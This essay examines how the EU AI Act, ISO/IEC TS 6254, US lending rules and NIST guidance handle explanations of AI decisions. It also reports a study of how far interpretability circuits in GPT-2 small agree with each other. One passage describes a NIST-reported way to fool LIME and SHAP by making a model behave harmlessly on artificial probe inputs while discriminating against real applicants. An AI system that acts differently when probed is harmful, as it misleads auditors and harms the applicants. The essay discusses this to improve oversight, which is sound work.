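The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people for credit or rank job applicants. A company that provides such a system must prepare technical documentation, and *Annex IV* of the Act lists what it must contain. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) covers the technical measures that help the organisations using the system ("deployers") interpret its outputs.

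A provider could answer point 2(b) by describing the type of model and its training objective, by attaching a SHAP chart, or perhaps by reporting a circuit. Point 2(b) covers design specifications, so on its plainest reading a provider has to describe what its engineers built but doesn't have to find out what the model learned.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use have to include information for explaining the output only "where applicable", but they must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The word "correct" may matter most, because a provider that tells deployers to rely on a misleading heat map has arguably given them incorrect information. Nobody can test that reading until the rule applies.

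The Act is much more specific about accuracy than about explanations. Annex IV requires providers to describe their testing procedures and metrics, include dated and signed test reports, and say why the performance metrics suit the system. It doesn't explicitly require the same for explanations. Point 2(g), on testing, also covers the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 13. An authority could therefore read it as requiring tests of explanations, but a provider could easily miss this.

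Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give the explanation, but often didn't build the model and depends on what the provider supplied.

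The right in Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides it, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already does so for many automated decisions. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, summarises the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An algorithm had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually used. The judges added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation, but they did not require this.

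BEUC wants the EU to publish guidelines on Article 86 because it fears that without them the right to an explanation will become "a purely formal obligation". It wants explanations to cover the data used and how they led to the outcome, in enough detail for people to recognise a breach and complain. It doesn't propose any test of whether an explanation is true, so someone could base a complaint on a clear explanation that names the wrong factor.

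Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason for the delay. They left Annex IV unchanged.

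Article 86 was not postponed and formally applied from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Some private credit models may therefore never need the documentation.

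General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the code of practice for their providers as a voluntary way to meet those rules. The code's safety chapter, from July 2025, mentions making a model's written reasoning transparent as an example of an emerging safety measure. A company can sign the code without using that technique, and reading a model's written reasoning isn't the same as examining its internal computations.

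### Standards for transparency, and a list of methods

EU laws often set general goals and leave the technical detail to "harmonised" standards. A company that follows one may presume that its system meets the matching legal requirements, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025). This applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies with a joint committee on AI.

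The work is late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed it up, calling this an exceptional and temporary measure. By July 2026 they had published a standard on quality management, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office. The standards on transparency and human oversight, which are closest to Articles 13 and 14, were still in development. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a September draft of the human oversight standard.

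Neither is likely to prescribe a method. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft as requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, so the draft will probably stay general enough to suit both hospitals and banks. Luxembourg's list of the main drafts includes none devoted to explanation methods.

In September 2025, the international bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability (ISO/IEC, 2025). It contains a "non-exhaustive" list of approaches that organisations can use to comply with regulations, including ablation, explanations added after training, and models simple enough to read directly. Although it is a formal standard, it lets developers choose among methods, and almost any common technique probably fits under one of its headings.

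TS 6254 defines an explanation as an expression, in terms people can understand, of either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision", whether or not it affected the actual one. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of her postcode, but her income is low enough that a reasonable lender would have refused her anyway. "Your income is too low" would then be a justification, and therefore an explanation, even though the model never used her income.

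ISO and IEC also define "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the outcomes predicted from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. Measuring this might not expose the problem, because if most people in the rejected postcodes have low incomes, the income explanation will predict most decisions correctly. The specification allows explanations for end users to put ease of understanding and control ahead of faithfulness. This is sensible because an applicant can do more with advice about her income than with a description of the model's layers, but a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know about the postcode.

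TS 6254 has a section on evaluating explanations and an annex on concerns and limitations. Following it doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. But under Annex IV, a provider that hasn't applied harmonised standards must describe its own solutions and list any other technical specifications it used. Listing TS 6254 would look reassuring, but it wouldn't show that the provider's explanations are accurate. The European committee's remit also includes considering whether to adopt international standards, so parts of the specification could gain more legal weight later.

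### How SHAP and LIME entered guidance

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required American lenders to give applicants the main reasons for turning them down. Its official commentary doesn't require any single method for finding the reasons behind a credit score, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants at or just above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. Lenders may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

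The two methods can give different answers, both of them permissible. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. Compared with applicants near the pass mark, who average 35 and 38, she falls short by 15 on income and 8 on credit history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, who average 40 and 55, she falls short by 20 and 25, so credit history is the main reason.

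SHAP has the same ambiguity because its scores depend on the comparison group. For a simple linear model, the calculation is also much the same. The commentary is much older than SHAP, so lenders who adopted SHAP already had a rule that allowed this kind of answer. That may help explain why SHAP became popular in credit, though convenient software probably mattered too.

In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that a model's complexity didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau also warned that explanations computed after training only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for some models.

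*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes LIME and SHAP as examples of explanation methods and reports a way to fool them. Both methods query a model with altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. A dishonest lender could therefore build a system that discriminates against real applicants but applies a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule. One of NIST's four principles is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. The loan explanation based on income would fail that principle, though it fits the ISO definition.

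NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its broader *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models, but leaves the choice of method to them.

Financial supervisors have mostly watched what banks do. The European Banking Authority consulted banks about machine learning in the models that set their capital requirements, and its 2023 summary of the replies includes Shapley values among the tools banks reported using. In *Managing explanations* (2025), the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, warned that current explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. It found that most international rules on model risk are high-level and that few national authorities have issued specific guidance. It also suggested that supervisors might accept models that are harder to explain if they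 perform better and banks add other safeguards.

Engineers are making similar choices under the AI Act. The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to engineering practices for complying with Article 13, presents "explainability techniques" as a way to make a system's operation transparent. The suggestion is reasonable, but Article 13 never mentions such techniques. A company that follows the guide will probably start with the tools its staff already know.

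| Text or practice | Legal weight | Method named |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: Annex IV, Articles 13 and 86 | Binding, mostly from December 2027 | None |
| Commentary to Regulation B | Official interpretation of a binding rule | Two comparisons with average scores, as examples |
| NIST's 2021 report | Voluntary | SHAP and LIME, as examples |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary | A list of approaches to choose from |
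| Banks' replies to the European Banking Authority | Firms' own choice | Shapley values |

SHAP is common in regulated finance even though none of these binding texts requires it. The official documents that discuss SHAP or similar methods describe the methods' faults fairly openly. It is hard to tell whether firms pass those warnings on, because they rarely publish their model documentation. The AI Act will do little to change this, since providers have to keep the Annex IV documentation available to authorities but don't have to publish it.

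### Whether two analysts would file the same explanation

Mahale tested what might happen if a provider based its documentation on a circuit. In this scenario, two competent analysts study the same model with the same software but choose different reasonable settings. If their statements would contradict each other, an authority can't put much weight on either.

The test used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. Mahale varied seven choices: the objective for the circuit search, the replacement for removed activations, the method of corrupting prompts, the measure of circuit quality, the cut-off for circuit size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from published code. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes.

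Of the 15,840 settings that ran, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the cut-off, which left 7,561. The losses varied widely by quality measure. Sufficiency lost 78% of its settings, while comprehensiveness lost almost none, so its share of the sample rose from a quarter to 52%.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement for the person overseeing the system. The main version gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed, so there are nine possible statements. Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because variation in its output would have mixed with the variation between circuits.

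The flip rate is the chance that two different settings, drawn at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of settings, n is the number that produce a given statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts produce statement A five times, B three times and C twice. Then F = 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) / 90, or about 69%. With nine statements and many settings, the highest possible rate is about 89%.

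Mahale found a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, in 41.1% of the settings, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, in 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. A simpler statement for the person affected by a decision had only two possible versions, but it still flipped 39.5% of the time.

Standardising one choice didn't help much:

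| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Quality measure | 59.4% |
| Replacement for removed activations | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size cut-off | 70.7% |
| Corruption of prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

A standards committee could easily set a rule for the wrong methodological choice. The combination of replacement activations and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size and the quality measure for only 0.7%, but the quality measure had the largest effect on the final statement.

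Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections never disagreed with others of the same size. Judging from Mahale's counts, these large circuits all produced the "early layers, distributed" statement and account for 2,692 of its 3,107 cases. So the contradiction between the two most common statements comes partly from comparing very large circuits with very small ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold set in advance. With size left in the statement, the rate at each size up to 2,000 connections was between 34% and 58%.

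Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. A random selection of 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so it always produces the same statement. This made random circuits seem more consistent at first, with a flip rate of 67.7%. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones flipped 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%. The search therefore finds something that random selection does not, and Mahale says explicitly that the study doesn't show that circuits are no better than random.

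The circuits differ in structure, with the median pair sharing only 4% of its connections, and they don't appear to do the same job either. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. The pairs agreed on 60% of examples, about what one would expect from two unrelated circuits with the same accuracy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

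Mahale uses these results to propose a rule for filings. The company lists every setting a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It can file a claim only if the share of settings that produce the most common statement is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance. In the study that share was 41.1%, so the claim fails at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. An authority could apply the rule without deciding which setting is right.

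However, the rule measures agreement, and analysts can agree on something false. If every analyst used one library's default settings, they would all file the same statement, whether or not it was true. The citation requirement makes this worse in a field with a strong de facto standard, because when researchers have published only one way of doing something, a company has few alternatives to list and its claim passes easily. The rule would work best alongside a separate test of faithfulness.

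The study gives every combination of options equal weight, including some that perhaps nobody has used together, whereas real auditors often share training and habits. The 73.2% therefore also doesn't estimate how often two real auditors would disagree. Mahale argues that the true figure is at least as high because the library lacks some defensible options, but adding options could lower it if they mostly produced the common statement.

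Mahale acknowledges that the study covers one small model and one task. A plan for a second model, Pythia-160m, was public but not yet carried out when the paper appeared in August 2026. The indirect-object task doesn't involve decisions about credit or jobs, and the AI Act doesn't require providers to file a circuit. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability "the obvious source" of evidence for Annex IV, but a plain description of the system's design may be enough to satisfy it. The study is good evidence that circuit analysis isn't ready for this use, but weaker evidence about the documentation companies will prepare.

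Applying the same procedure to SHAP, which banks already use, would be more useful. An analyst could list the defensible sets of background data, compute the main reason for each refusal with each set, and report how often that reason changes. This would take little computation compared with a search for circuits, and the result would apply directly to the reasons lenders give applicants.

### Naming a method or requiring tested properties

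The best argument for naming methods is that companies and authorities need to know what will be accepted. The 2026 amendment cites late guidance and standards as a reason to fear that member states will apply the rules unevenly. A small company can follow a named method more easily than it can defend one it chose itself. If every lender uses the same method, an authority can also rerun the calculation and compare lenders.

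But a regulator would have to specify every choice in the method. A rule that only required SHAP would leave the choice of background data to the user, and that choice could change the main reason given for a refusal. Mahale's results suggest that circuits also need a full specification, since fixing any single choice still left the flip rate at 59% or higher.

A complete recipe would be hard to withdraw if it turned out to be weak. Companies would buy software for it, train staff in it and build their records around it. These are close to the conditions that David identified for lock-in. Research also moves much faster than legislation. A legislator choosing a popular method in the summer of 2024 might have picked sparse autoencoders, but simple probes outperformed them less than a year later. Anthropic revised its July 2026 lens for reading activations within about three months, while the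 AI Act's high-risk rules will start more than three years after the Act became law.

If the rules neither specify a method nor set a test, companies can choose whichever explanation is cheapest or most flattering, and de facto standards will fill the gap. This is roughly the situation under the AI Act now. This risk is more immediate than that of a weak method becoming compulsory, because none of the European texts discussed here requires one.

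A regulator could instead require evidence that an explanation has certain properties. Suppose a lender says that high debt was the main reason for a refusal. The regulator could ask it to show that lowering the debt figure changes the model's output as the explanation implies, and to report how often the main reason changes under other reasonable settings. The lender could also run the explanation method on a model trained with shuffled outcomes, to check that the explanations depend on what the real model learned. A company could use SHAP, a circuit, a readable model or something newer, provided its explanations passed these tests.

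Under the AI Act, providers already choose their own accuracy metrics, explain why those metrics suit the system, and sign the test reports. Extending this approach to explanations would require few new rules or procedures.

Tests of properties have problems too. Somebody has to set the pass marks, and a company can tune an explanation to pass a known test. The tests can become routine before anyone understands them well, as the 2018 check for saliency maps did. Regulators would therefore need to revise them regularly, which is easier in guidance than in a statute. Lan and colleagues also recommend that guidelines set only minimal requirements.

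Regulation B's commentary partly shows how to combine the two approaches. It gives lenders two example methods and lets them use any other that gives similar results. However, the two methods can disagree, and no one has to check which is more faithful to the lender's model. The drafters of the European transparency standard could also list methods as examples, but state the known failures of each and require a faithfulness test for whichever method a company picks. They have until December 2027, when the first high-risk rules apply.
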